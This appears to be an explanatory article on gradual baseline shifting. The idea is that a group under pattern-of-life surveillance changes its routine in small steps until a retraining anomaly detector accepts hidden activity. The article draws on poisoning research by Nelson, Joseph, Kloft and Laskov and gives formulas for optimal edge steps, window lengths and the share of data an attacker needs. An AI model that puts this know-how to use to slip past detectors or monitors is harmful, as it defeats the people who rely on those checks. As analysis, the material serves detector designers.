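# Gradual baseline shifting against pattern-of-life anomaly detection

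## How pattern-of-life systems learn what is normal

Pattern-of-life analysis is the study of the regular movements, schedules and communications of a person, group or place. Intelligence services and armed forces use it to learn what ordinary activity looks like so that they can notice departures from it, such as a depot sending out lorries at an odd hour, a headquarters doubling its radio traffic, or a commuter who stops going to work. Software now does much of this work by keeping a description of normal behaviour, called the baseline, and comparing each new observation with it. Ordinary life changes, so many baselines have to change too. If a baseline follows recent behaviour, the people under observation could, in principle, shift it by changing what they do.

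### Tracks, stops and call records

Pattern-of-life systems usually learn from movement data. Airborne radar that detects moving vehicles on the ground was tested in the Gulf War, when people mostly had to interpret the readings themselves. Better trackers later made it possible to follow a single vehicle, and software can extract a routine from the resulting tracks, as Liu explains in *Pattern-of-life extraction and anomaly detection using GMTI data* (2019). Many systems compress tracks into stay points, each of which records a place, an arrival time, a departure time and an identity. This makes months of data manageable but discards detours, speeds and very short stops.

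Communications leave a pattern too. Étienne Voutaz of the Swiss defence procurement office points out in *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (2025) that encryption now hides the content of most messages but leaves the metadata, which shows who contacted whom and when. An analyst can treat these contacts as a network and watch for changes in its shape without reading the messages.

In US defence intelligence, the broader method is called activity-based intelligence. Analysts tag each report with a place and time when it is collected. They combine imagery, intercepts and human reports before anyone studies a single source in depth, and they favour no sensor over another. They return to archived data when a later event makes an old observation meaningful. They use the combined record to build a picture of normal activity, and they revise that picture when a new pattern becomes established.

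### From records to an alert

A depot might send out an average of 40 lorries a week, with a standard deviation of 5. Those two numbers are enough for a crude baseline. The anomaly score of a week with x departures is |x − 40| / 5, its distance from the average in standard deviations. The operator chooses a threshold, say 2.6, and the system flags any week with fewer than 27 departures or more than 53. The tolerance radius is the distance from the baseline at which flagging begins, here 13 lorries. If the weekly counts follow a bell curve, about 1% of innocent weeks will be flagged. A smaller radius would catch more of what matters but raise more false alarms, and the data don't determine which radius to use.

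Modern detectors replace the two numbers with something richer, but the steps stay the same. Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi (2026), in *IBAD*, score whole days. They borrow a technique from text analysis that finds the topics in a pile of documents, and treat each day as a document whose "words" are activities at particular times. From a US travel survey they recovered six templates, among them the nine-to-five working day, the school day and the day at home. Any real day is a mixture of templates. For each person, a neural network reads the earlier days and forecasts the mixture for the next one, and the anomaly score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

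score = Σ θₖ log(θₖ / θ̂ₖ)

where θₖ is the observed share of template k and θ̂ₖ the forecast share. Suppose the forecast is 70% work, 25% leisure and 5% home. A day of 60%, 30% and 10% scores about 0.03. A day of 10%, 20% and 70% scores about 1.6.

A simple test can detect anomalies better than a neural network. *NUMOSIM* (Stanford, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a public test set of 200,000 simulated residents of Los Angeles, with four weeks of clean data for learning and four weeks with inserted anomalies for testing. Some of the anomalies recur. For example, a person who used to visit a place once a month now goes every weekend, though each visit looks normal on its own. Three neural networks adapted from work on buses and taxis identified the anomalous people little better than chance. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous person scores higher than a randomly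 chosen normal one, was between 0.50 and 0.52. A simple test of whether each person's rate of visits to each place had changed reached 0.65.

### Whose past, and how much of it

An entity baseline draws only on the watched entity's past behaviour, while a population baseline draws on many entities, of which the watched one supplies a small share. *BeSTAD* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual case against relying on the population, using the example of a healthcare worker on night shifts whose midnight commute is strange for the city but ordinary for her. A population baseline can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a real change. If an office worker switches to nights, she joins a large group of people who already work them, so a population baseline may not flag her, although her own history would show a sharp break.

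Many designs therefore mix the two. BeSTAD sorts everybody's trips into six shared clusters, then builds a profile of each person from the share of trips in each cluster, the order of the clusters, and the variety and number of trips. It compares each person's profile from a past period with one from a later period and adds up six weighted measures of change. On 6,000 people from NUMOSIM, this gave an AUROC of 0.775. The average precision, which is higher when real anomalies are concentrated near the top of the ranked list, was only 0.0096. Xie and colleagues attribute the low figure to the method flagging any large change of routine, including changes that the data set does not label as anomalies. That explanation is fair, but an analyst would still have to check many unlabelled cases to find the labelled anomalies.

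The baseline's relation to time matters as much as its source. BeSTAD learns from a past period and then stays fixed. A second design relearns the baseline at intervals from a retraining window, the most recent stretch of data, and forgets everything older. A third updates with every observation, often by a rule such as

new baseline = (1 − α) × old baseline + α × latest observation

where α is a small number that sets the speed. If the depot grows for good from 40 lorries a week to 47, a ten-week window that moves forward every week will absorb the change completely after ten weeks. Continuous updating with α = 0.1 closes about half the gap in seven weeks and the rest ever more slowly. A fixed baseline never closes it.

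These designs can overlap in practice. IBAD forecasts a person's next day from their recent days, so its baseline shifts with their behavior even if nobody retrains the network. Azarijoo and colleagues present this as an advantage because the model can weigh recent days against distant ones and cope with mild drift, such as when someone moves house and resumes their old routine somewhere else.

Designers of a moving baseline also have to decide whether to include flagged observations when they update it. If they exclude these observations, a depot that has really doubled in size could trigger alarms indefinitely. Including them will eventually lead the model to classify the larger size as normal, whatever the cause of the growth.

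### Why operators retrain

Every model learns from a finite stretch of data and assumes that the future will resemble it. That assumption fails under concept drift, when the data the model has to describe changes over time. Voutaz considers military and intelligence models especially exposed to drift because their sensors respond to their surroundings. For instance, models that detect objects in thermal images do much worse when temperature and humidity change with the seasons. The usual remedy is retraining, which can require a lot of data and energy. One variant adds a new model to a group of existing ones whenever conditions shift. Without a remedy, the model gives wrong answers, and in the worst case the systems that rely on it behave unpredictably. Voutaz also notes that there is no comprehensive benchmark for the effect of drift on modern models, so operators have little evidence for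 deciding how often to retrain.

The first sign that an anomaly detector's baseline is stale is a large number of alerts. An operator who watches 10,000 entities with a false-alarm rate of 1% a week gets about 100 false alerts every week, even when nothing has happened. If ten of the entities do something in a given week that the operator would want to know about, and the detector catches eight, there will be about 108 alerts, and about 93% of the analysts' checks will find nothing of interest.

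If the depot's average rises from 40 lorries a week to 47 but its baseline stays the same, the chance of a false alarm in any week increases from about 1% to about 12%, because a week of 54 departures is no longer rare. If one entity in ten grows by the same proportion, the weekly total of false alerts roughly doubles, to about 205.

The operator can hire more analysts, widen the tolerance radius for everyone and miss more anomalies, or have the system relearn the baselines from recent weeks. Relearning brings the count back to about 100 with no loss of sensitivity to sudden events. Its practical advantage over the other two options is so large that it needs no special justification in day-to-day work, and the pressure to do it grows with the number of entities under watch.

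### HAYSTAC, the public example

The best-documented attempt to build such detectors for intelligence use is HAYSTAC (Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization), a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started from the problem that real movement records rarely come with a reliable list of which movements were anomalous, so nobody can tell how many a detector missed. IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* (2022) describes the solution, which is to simulate the movements of a whole population, have one group of teams insert particular activities, and have another group try to find them. The organisers know which activities were inserted, so they can count how many a detector misses.

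The programme's fact sheet, IARPA's *HAYSTAC* (2025), gives two targets. Detectors should identify 80% of anomalous activity, and the activity that teams generate to look normal should be only 10% detectable. The targets conflict by design, since better detectors make the generators' task harder and vice versa. The evaluation also counts false alarms, but the published targets include no number for them. As the arithmetic above shows, a detector with an 80% detection rate could be useful or unusable depending on how many false alarms it raises.

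Eight organisations led teams at the launch, including Raytheon, L3Harris and Leidos, according to ODNI's *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023). By June 2025 the fact sheet listed two, Deloitte Consulting and Novateur Research Solutions, with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, MITRE and Oak Ridge National Laboratory as testers. IARPA first planned four years in phases of 18, 18 and 12 months, but the 2025 fact sheet cuts the last phase to eight months, for a total of 44. Counting from the May 2023 announcement, the program would end around the start of 2027.

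IARPA has not published comparative results from the trials in these documents, but papers it funded indicate the state of the art. Novateur researchers co-wrote both NUMOSIM and BeSTAD. Rahman, Gudavalli and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent results in *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection*. They turn a person's history into an image in which each row is a day and each column a time of day, so that a neural network can compare this Tuesday at nine with every other morning at nine. They tested the method on four simulated data sets. An independent red team inserted the anomalies into the two from Tokyo and kept its rules secret.

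| Simulated data | People | Period covered | Share of people with anomalies | Average precision, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, stops only | 80,381 | 28 days, then 27 test days | 0.47% | 0.65 |
| Atlanta, stops only | 3,000 | 450 days, then 14 test days | 5.0% | 0.71 |
| Tokyo, stops only | 80,463 | 120 days in all | 0.57% | 0.78 |
| Tokyo, position every 10 seconds | 18,469 | 33 days, then 33 test days | 46.4% | 1.00 |

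The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because almost half the people in that set are anomalous. Random guessing would score about 0.46 there, compared with less than 0.01 in Los Angeles. The scores of 0.65 and 0.78 are more impressive because anomalies are rare in those sets. However, Rahman and colleagues trained the network on labelled examples of anomalies, which an operator seldom has, and they describe verified real-world labels as scarce.

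The anomalies that the paper describes in detail were also abrupt. One simulated person visited 37 places in the 33-day baseline period and then 86 in a single day, most of them new. A version of the network that could compare only moments within the same day kept 79% of the full model's score at locating anomalies in the detailed Tokyo data, while a version that could compare only across days kept 39%. Tests of this kind mostly reward detecting sudden breaks. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks contain no controlled drift, and they leave robustness to seasonal schedules, relocation and evolving routines as an open question. NUMOSIM and BeSTAD have the same limitation, since both learn from one period, freeze the result and test on the next. IBAD's benchmark replaces a single day in each person's record with a day from another context or another person, which is also a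 sudden break.

Research on generating movement data uses detectors to evaluate the results. *TrajGenAgent* (2026) presents a language-model system for producing realistic movement records and measures how well BeSTAD and a second detector can distinguish them from real ones. The generator succeeds if the detectors do no better than chance.

### What the public record leaves out

Accounts of fielded systems are much less detailed. One exception is Thomas Spahr's 2024 account of Raven Sentry in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. US intelligence staff in Afghanistan used this model to try to forecast insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. It learned from records of earlier attacks and from open information such as weather, calendar events, news reports and commercial satellite images. Spahr put its accuracy at about 70% by October 2020, and the project ended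 with the 2021 withdrawal. Raven Sentry looked for conditions like those of past attacks, whereas a pattern-of-life detector looks for departures from uneventful days, so the 70% figure does not measure how well pattern-of-life detectors work.

There is no public information on how operational pattern-of-life systems are retrained, including the length of the retraining window, the interval between updates, whether flagged observations enter the next baseline, whether a person approves the new version before it goes live, and whether anyone keeps the old one. Voutaz describes retraining as the usual remedy for military and intelligence models in general, but names no system. It is reasonable to infer that many operational baselines move, because the expected number of false alarms leaves operators few alternatives, but how fast any particular baseline moves is unknown outside the organisation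 that runs it.

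## What gradual baseline shifting is, and what it is not

Gradual baseline shifting happens when a group under observation changes its routine in steps small enough to pass as normal, and the detector updates its baseline to include them. Over time, the detector comes to accept activity that the original baseline would have flagged. If the baseline stayed fixed, the same slow change would eventually set off an alarm.

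The definition can be made exact. Write N₀ for the range of behaviour that the original baseline accepts, Nₜ for the range it accepts after relearning at step t, xₜ for what the group does at step t, and A for the hidden activity. After n steps the shift is complete if

- A ∉ N₀: the original baseline would flag the activity;
- xₜ ∈ Nₜ₋₁ for every t from 1 to n: the baseline in force at the time accepts each step;
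- A ∈ Nₙ: the new baseline accepts the activity.

Gradual baseline shifting also requires that the watched group's own steps cause the change in the baseline. If a whole city starts working nights, night-time journeys will become normal in a population baseline whatever the group does, so that change doesn't count as baseline shifting by the group.

The depot can meet these conditions easily. Its original baseline allows 27 to 53 lorries a week, so the detector would flag an operation that needed 60 departures in one week. If the depot first settles at 47 lorries a week, most weeks stay within the allowed range, and the baseline gradually rises to 47. The range then becomes 34 to 60, which includes the operation. An operation that needs 80 departures is harder because the baseline would have to reach 67, and the detector would flag a week of 67 under the original baseline. The depot would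 have to increase departures in stages, waiting at each stage for the baseline to catch up.

A baseline has a width as well as a centre. The depot's radius is 2.6 standard deviations, so if the standard deviation of the weekly counts rose from 5 to 8, the radius would grow to about 21. The detector would then accept 60 departures in a week even though the average was still 40.

### Where the idea came from

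Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* proposed catching intruders by comparing each computer user's behaviour with a profile of their past behaviour. She conceded that a person might escape detection by changing their behaviour gradually. Blaine Nelson treated the problem mathematically in a 2005 master's thesis on virus detection at the University of California, Berkeley, and analysed it further with Anthony Joseph in 2006.

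*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) presents the model in its simplest form. The detector is a sphere of fixed radius centred on the average of its training data, and it treats everything inside the sphere as normal. An adversary who wants it to accept a particular point outside the sphere places new data just inside the boundary, on the side nearest that point. Each round of relearning moves the centre towards the point, until the sphere contains it.

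The detector in this model relearns only from observations it has already accepted. This stops anyone from moving the sphere with a few extreme points, but it doesn't stop small steps. A detector that also relearns from flagged observations is easier to move, because a sudden jump is enough. But the jump sets off alarms, so a group that wants to avoid attention still has a reason to go slowly.

Nelson and Joseph assumed a detector that keeps every observation, so each new one counts for less. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that keeps only a fixed number of observations, as a retraining window does, and found it much easier to shift. In their model, the adversary can add data but can't alter the data already stored. A unit under surveillance is usually in the same position, since it can't edit the observer's archive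 but adds to it whenever a vehicle leaves the gate.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used the name "Boiling Frog", after the frog that fails to notice slowly warming water, for strategies that add a little more misleading traffic to a computer network each week. The method widened the baseline by making ordinary traffic more variable.

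The term "frog-boiling attack" comes from *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009). They attacked a system in which computers estimate the delays between them by telling each other their positions on an imaginary map. Malicious computers reported false positions, each only slightly wrong, so outlier filters accepted them. Chan-Tin and colleagues acknowledge that similar attacks had appeared before.

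The 2009 attack differs from gradual baseline shifting in two ways. It relied on false reports, whereas when a depot sends out more lorries, the observer accurately records real departures. It was also meant to disrupt the system, while gradual baseline shifting leaves the detector working but unable to detect one kind of activity. A ship that broadcast a slightly false position every day would be closer to the 2009 attack than to the depot example.

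A false report takes almost no resources to produce, but a real increase in tempo uses fuel, vehicles and working hours for as long as it lasts. Checking whether the data are authentic will expose false reports but will find nothing wrong with a real change.

### Its place among attacks on learning systems

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by three properties. The first is whether the attack influences the data the system learns from (causative) or works only on the finished model (exploratory). The second is whether it makes the system miss what it should catch (an integrity violation) or produce so many misses and false alarms that nobody can use it (an availability violation). The third is whether it aims at one particular act or at any act that gets through, with many degrees in between. The first two properties give four cases for a pattern-of-life system.

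| | The system misses the activity | The system becomes unusable |
|---|---|---|
| **The group influences what the system learns** | Gradual baseline shifting: the routine changes until the activity looks normal | Misleading training: odd behaviour distorts the baseline, which then flags ordinary days |
| **The group leaves the learning alone** | Evasion: the group disguises the activity to fit the baseline as it stands | Flooding: harmless oddities set off so many alarms that the operator stops looking |

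The sphere model describes a causative attack on integrity, which is targeted because the adversary has one act in mind from the start. An attack by a group that wanted more room to act unnoticed, but had no particular operation planned, would be closer to indiscriminate.

Barreno and colleagues also use "attack" for what an adversary does to the learning system and "intrusion" for what the adversary does to the computers that system protects. It is similarly useful here to separate the baseline shift from the activity it hides. The hidden activity may take a single night, while the shift may last for months and consist entirely of lawful and harmless acts. An observer who examines any one week of the shift may therefore find nothing suspicious.

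Evasion is the related idea most easily confused with baseline shifting, because both end with the detector accepting something it was built to catch. In evasion, the group changes the operation and leaves the baseline unchanged. To evade the depot's original baseline, the operation could use at most 53 departures in a week. The two methods can also be combined. A depot that has raised its baseline to 44 could trim an operation of 60 departures to 57 and stay within the radius. This still meets the definition of baseline shifting as long as the original baseline would have flagged the trimmed operation, as it would here.

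Flooding sets off many alarms, while baseline shifting tries to avoid them. Kloft and Laskov call flooding a "red herring" attack and exclude it from their analysis of poisoning, the general name for influencing a model through the data it learns from. But flooding may also shift the baseline if operators respond to the alerts by relearning it and the flagged anomalies are included. That would be poisoning, but not gradual baseline shifting, which requires the detector to accept each step.

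Decoys, such as dummy vehicles, change what the observer sees on a given day. A decoy that appears once affects a single observation. If dummy lorries stood in the depot yard every night for months, they would also enter the baseline, and real lorries could later replace them without changing the count. This is poisoning with false data, like the reports in the frog-boiling attack, although the observer's camera would accurately record what was in front of it.

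Hidden triggers, also called backdoors, are a form of poisoning with a much narrower effect. The adversary plants training examples that make a model give a chosen answer whenever a particular mark is present, such as a sticker on a road sign, and behave normally otherwise. Gradual baseline shifting needs no mark. Once the depot's range has moved up to 60, a week of 60 departures counts as normal, whatever the lorries look like or carry.

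### Deliberate and ordinary drift

Gradual baseline shifting always produces concept drift, usually of the kind that drift research calls "incremental" rather than "gradual". Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, call drift "incremental" if the data pass through a series of intermediate states, and "gradual" if the old and new states alternate, with the new one becoming more frequent. A depot that slowly goes from 40 lorries to 60 drifts incrementally. If it instead mixed ordinary weeks of 40 with increasingly frequent weeks of 60, the drift would be gradual in their sense, but a detector using the original baseline would flag the first week of 60.

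Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish three things that may look alike in a data stream. Valid drift is a real change in the source, which the model should follow. Noise consists of unintentional errors, which the model should ignore. Adversarial drift occurs when someone inserts false data to damage the system while avoiding easy detection. They argue that existing drift detectors can't tell valid drift from adversarial drift because they measure how far new data differ from old without considering the content. Rejecting all unfamiliar data would not help, because the model could then never adapt.

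They also distinguish two kinds of adversarial drift. In one, the attacker inserts isolated bad records, some of which outlier filters may catch. In the other, the false records form a coherent pattern of their own, which such filters miss. A real unit that slowly changes its routine shows the same kind of coherence without anyone having to design it.

Two of their assumptions don't apply here. They expect malicious data to be a small part of the stream, which is reasonable for a population baseline. With an entity baseline, the watched group supplies all the data, so there is no honest majority to compare it with. They also describe adversarial drift as false data, but the depot's drift is valid by their own test because the source has really changed, and a model that follows the change describes the depot correctly. The model fails only as a warning system, because its operator uses unusualness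 as a proxy for danger, and the activity can become usual while staying just as dangerous.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, use almost the same term for a different process. In their setting, attackers send test inputs to a trained classifier, learn from its outputs what it lets through, and then submit malicious items of that kind. The data change because the attackers have changed their methods, so the drift results from evasion, not poisoning. They identify this drift by three features: only the malicious items change, the direction of the change depends on the classifier in use, and the attackers' purpose is to defeat that classifier.

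Gradual baseline shifting fits these marks badly. There may be no malicious items before the final act, because everything until then is routine. The size of the steps does depend on the detector, since each must stay within its tolerance radius, but a cautious group could succeed without knowing the radius by taking smaller steps than necessary. The remaining mark is purpose, which is not visible in movement data.

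### Hard cases and the question of intent

Suppose the depot grows from 40 lorries a week to 47 because it has taken over deliveries from a site that closed. Nobody means to deceive anyone. A year later a new commander orders an operation that needs 60 departures in a week, and the detector accepts it. This case meets every condition in the definition, and the miss is the same as if someone had planned it from the start. If no operation follows, the detector has missed nothing, but it would still have missed one had it occurred.

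A definition based on behaviour still applies when an exercise is both real training and cover for an attack. The troops move, the detector treats the movement as normal, and the baseline shifts to include it. If the definition required an intention to deceive, classifying the exercise would depend on which purpose came first, and the people involved might disagree about that. The officers running the exercise may believe it is only training while their superiors plan to use it as cover.

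A group that keeps a high tempo from its first observed day is not an example of gradual baseline shifting. Its original baseline already includes that activity, so nothing has shifted. The detector fails to flag the high tempo, just as it would after a gradual shift. An old copy of the baseline could reveal a slow climb from 40 to 47, but this group's oldest copy is as high as its newest. Comparison with similar groups might still show that its tempo is unusual.

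Radio silence is harder to classify. If a headquarters stops transmitting overnight, the detector will flag the drop. If the detector also learns from flagged observations, silent days will fill the retraining window until silence becomes normal. This is not gradual baseline shifting, because the baseline moved by a step that the detector flagged. A headquarters that cut its traffic a little each month would meet the definition, and the hidden activity would then be an absence of transmissions. Radio silence before an attack, which might have served as a warning, would no longer stand out. However, a detector trained on silence is likely to flag even a modest return to transmitting. The same happens in a milder form at the depot, where a detector with a baseline of 47 lorries flags a week of 30, which it used to accept.

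These cases suggest leaving intent out of the definition. An observer can check the other conditions by running the old and new baselines on the same week of stored data and comparing the results, but that comparison can't establish intent, since the innocent depot and the deceptive one may produce identical counts. A detector's designer also has to deal with the failure whether or not anyone meant to cause it.

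The best argument for including intent in the definition is that a deliberate shift is likely to be more effective. Kloft and Laskov assume that the adversary knows the model exactly and pushes it straight towards the hidden activity, whereas innocent change isn't directed at that activity. If the baseline is a single number, such as a weekly count, it can only move up or down, so innocent growth will often help to hide the activity anyway. Innocent change helps less when the baseline has many features. With 50 independent features on comparable scales, a change in a random direction typically covers only about 14% of its length (1/√50) towards any given target. The true figure could be much higher, because real organisations don't change at random. A unit that is growing tends to do more of everything, including the things it would do before an operation.

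Intent therefore affects how often a shift leads to a miss and how far the baseline moves, but not whether a shift has taken place. Once someone notices the shift, intent also determines the right response, which is to accept the new baseline if the growth is innocent and to investigate if the shift is deliberate. Telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the movement record, such as orders, intercepted conversations or a plausible commercial reason for the extra lorries.

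## How far a moving baseline can be pushed

How far a group can push its baseline depends on how much past data the detector keeps and on who else supplies data to it. For the sphere model, Nelson and Joseph calculated both effects exactly for a detector that keeps all its past data, and Kloft and Laskov did so for one that discards old data. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, use the sphere as a theoretical starting point before they turn to practical systems. Pattern-of-life detectors are more complicated, but many of them also rely on an average that shifts with the data they accept.

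### The centroid detector

Kloft and Laskov call this design a centroid detector, because it reduces its training data to their average, or centroid. Suppose it stores n observations, x₁ to xₙ, each a list of numbers such as lorry departures, radio messages and hours of activity. The baseline is

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and the tolerance radius r stays fixed. At the depot, which has a single feature, c is 40 lorries a week and r is 13.

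The centre may wander in many directions, but only movement towards the hidden activity A helps the group. The relative displacement D measures that part of the movement in radii:

D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

Here c₀ is the original centre, cᵢ is the centre after i new observations, and a is an arrow of length one pointing from c₀ to A. The dot product gives how far the centre has moved in the arrow's direction. If the depot's baseline has risen from 40 to 47, D is 7/13, or about 0.54.

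The detector accepts A once the centre is within one radius of it, so an activity three radii from the original centre needs D = 2. At the depot, that activity would be 79 departures in a week, and the baseline would have to reach 66 for the detector to accept it.

### The largest accepted step

The group's next observation is x = c + b, where c is the current centre and b is the step away from it. The detector accepts x only if the length of b is at most r. An accepted x moves the centre by a small fraction of b, and the useful part of that movement is proportional to b · a.

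For a step of a given length, b · a is largest when b points straight at A, and it increases with the length of the step. The detector rejects any step longer than r, so the best accepted step is b = r a, which puts the observation at the tolerance radius on the side facing A. The depot has only one feature, so its best week is one with exactly 53 departures.

Kloft and Laskov note that choosing the best step each time also moves the baseline furthest in total, both for a detector with unlimited memory and for the simplest kind of fixed-window detector. This isn't true of every problem. In chess, for example, choosing the best immediate move each time can lead to a poor result overall.

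### Unlimited memory and a fixed window

If the detector keeps everything and starts from n stored observations, the first edge step moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius, the second by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i steps,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The logarithm appears because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Rearranging gives i ≥ n(eᴰ − 1), so the number of observations the group needs grows exponentially with the displacement. Nelson and Joseph established this exponential growth, and Kloft and Laskov proved it again by the route shown here. Kloft and Laskov also doubted the result's practical value, because a detector that never discards old observations can't adjust to ordinary change.

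A detector with a fixed window has to discard something whenever it accepts a new observation. In the version that is easiest to analyse, it subtracts one copy of the current average:

new c = c + (x − c) / n

This is the continuous updating rule described earlier, with a weight of 1/n on the latest observation. An edge step now moves the centre by r/n no matter how many steps came before it, so

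D = i/n

Each window's worth of observations moves the baseline by another radius. A longer window slows this shift in proportion, but it slows the detector's adjustment to innocent change just as much.

The choice of which observation to discard matters less than one might expect. Discarding a stored observation at random gives the same movement on average. Kloft and Laskov also simulated discarding the observation most similar to the new one, a rule that looks safer because it preserves the variety of the older data. With 100 stored observations and between 2 and 100 features, the centre still moved at a steady rate. With few features, the total movement after 500 steps was comparable to the movement possible with unlimited memory. With many features, the centre moved faster than it does when the detector subtracts the average.

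### A true sliding window

An ordinary retraining window discards its oldest observation. Movement is linear both under this rule and under one that subtracts the average, but in the long run the sliding window lets the group move almost twice as fast. In the preprint of their paper, Kloft and Laskov treat the two rules as essentially equivalent because the group knows in advance what will leave in both cases.

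Suppose the group's behaviour moves towards A at a steady speed of v per observation. The window holds the latest n observations, evenly spaced along the line of travel, and their mean sits in the middle of them. It lags half a window behind the newest point. More exactly, the next observation to arrive will be (n + 1)/2 steps ahead of the mean, at a distance of v(n + 1)/2. The detector accepts it if that distance is no greater than r, so the group goes unflagged as long as

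v ≤ 2r / (n + 1)

The permitted movement over a whole window of n observations is 2rn/(n + 1), or just under two radii. When the detector subtracts the average instead, old observations lose weight but never leave the baseline completely. The baseline then lags a full window behind the group, which halves the permitted speed.

The derivation doesn't limit how long the drift can last. A sliding window tests how fast behaviour is changing, so it doesn't limit the total change unless someone compares the baseline with an older copy.

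A group that starts from an unmoved baseline takes time to reach full speed. The table assumes that the detector stores 100 observations and that the group supplies every new one, always exactly on the edge. The figures for unlimited memory and for subtracting the average come from Kloft and Laskov's formulas. The figures for the sliding window come from applying the same edge steps to a window that drops its original observations in random order.

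| Displacement needed (D) | Unlimited memory (at least) | Fixed window, average subtracted | Sliding window, oldest discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23 | 20 | 19 |
| 1 | 172 | 100 | 70 |
| 2 | 639 | 200 | 117 |
| 3 | 1,909 | 300 | 169 |

Unlimited memory makes little difference for an activity just outside the sphere, but for a distant one at D = 2, the group needs more than five times as many observations as it would against a sliding window.

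These are counts of observations, so the time a shift takes depends on how often observations arrive. Someone attacking a web server can send thousands of requests in an hour, while the depot produces one total a week. Against a sliding window of 100 weeks, even a perfectly executed shift to D = 2 would take 117 weeks, or more than two years. Against the ten-week window used earlier, it would take 13 weeks. An operator who shortens the window to keep up with ordinary change also shortens the time a deliberate shift would need.

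### When other people supply most of the data

So far the group has supplied every new observation. Now suppose it supplies only a share ν and the rest comes from innocent people whose behaviour still centres on c₀.

An edge step by the group moves the centre 1/n of a radius towards A. An innocent observation moves it back by D/n on average, because innocent behaviour lies D radii behind the centre. Weighting these by how often they occur gives the expected change in D per observation:

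[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

The push towards A stays constant while the pull back grows with D, so the centre slows down and settles where the two balance:

D = ν / (1 − ν)

Unlike the other two, Kloft and Laskov's third result does not depend on the number of observations. A group that supplies 5% of the data can move the baseline at most 0.053 radii, however long it continues. If n is 100, the baseline gets halfway to that limit in about 73 observations and 99% of the way in fewer than 500. Rearranged, the formula gives the smallest share that can produce a displacement D, ν = D/(1 + D), which is two thirds of all the data when D = 2.

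The ceiling applies to the centre's average position, but the centre also moves randomly around that average. With n = 100 and a 5% share, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.075 radii, which is larger than the ceiling. This movement is no more likely to be towards A than in any other direction, and it shrinks as the window grows. In a simulation with a window of 100,000, the average of ten runs followed the predicted curve closely for 500,000 observations.

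This derivation makes a simplification that favours the operator, by assuming that every innocent observation enters the data wherever the centre has moved. A real detector would start rejecting some of them as the sphere moved away, and rejected observations can't pull the centre back, so the group would meet less resistance the further it pushed.

Those rejections are false alarms, however, and the operator can count them. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap α on the false-alarm rate (earlier, the same letter stood for the speed of updating). If the detector rejects more than a fraction α of innocent observations, it goes back to a safe earlier state. Below the cap, the missing observations can help the group in two ways. They weaken the pull back, by a factor of 1 − α at worst. They also tend to lie on the side away from A, so the innocent observations that remain may average slightly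 closer to A, by at most α radii. The expected change per observation is then no more than

[ν + α(1 − ν) − (1 − ν)(1 − α)D] / n

and setting this to zero gives the new ceiling:

D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With a 5% share and a cap of 1%, the ceiling rises from 0.053 to 0.063. An operator who already expects false alarms in 1% of innocent weeks would have to set the cap higher, perhaps at 2%, but this raises the ceiling only slightly, to 0.074.

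The cap also changes the meaning of the two-thirds figure. Kloft and Laskov assume that innocent observations all lie within one radius of c₀, so a sphere whose centre had moved two radii would reject practically all of them. A share smaller than two thirds might be enough if nobody counted false alarms, because innocent observations would stop holding the centre back as it moved. With the cap in force, false alarms would reach it long before D reached 2.

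### Entity and population baselines

The attacker's share is close to 1 for an entity baseline and close to 0 for a large population baseline, so the two behave very differently. The table shows ν/(1 − ν) for some typical arrangements, assuming every entity contributes equally.

| What the baseline learns from | Attacker's share (ν) | Ceiling on D |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entities, one of which shifts | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
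| 10,000 entities, 50 of which shift together | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 10 similar depots, one of which shifts | 10% | 0.11 |
| Half the entity's own history, half a large population | about 50% | about 1 |
| The entity's own history alone | 100% | none |

A cap on false alarms doesn't protect the entity baseline. The cap relies on counting innocent observations that the detector wrongly rejects, but this baseline is built only from the depot's own weekly activity, so it has no observations from others to count.

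The relevant share, ν, is the combined share of all entities that shift together. If the ten similar depots belong to the same command and raise their tempo on the same orders, ν is 100% and the comparison group gives no protection. A mixed baseline with half its weight on the depot's own history can still be moved by up to about one radius, which is enough to hide any activity up to two radii from the original centre.

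The population baseline can be a poor detector despite its low ceiling, because D is measured in radii and a population's radius is usually wide. Suppose depots in a region average 40 departures a week, as the example depot does, with a standard deviation of 15 between depots. A threshold of 2.6 standard deviations gives a radius of 39, so the detector accepts up to 79 departures a week. The operation that needed a displacement of two radii under the entity baseline passes under the population baseline without any shift. The office worker who switched to nights escaped notice in the same way.

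The operator therefore chooses between two ways of missing activity at the depot. An entity baseline is sensitive to changes there, but the depot can gradually shift it. A population baseline is much harder to shift, though the activity may already fall within its normal range.

### A test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on an intrusion detector for web servers. They recorded 145,069 ordinary requests over ten days at a German research institute and drew a sample of 2,950. They also used 69 examples from 20 classes of known attack. The detector described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained and measured how far that description lay from the average.

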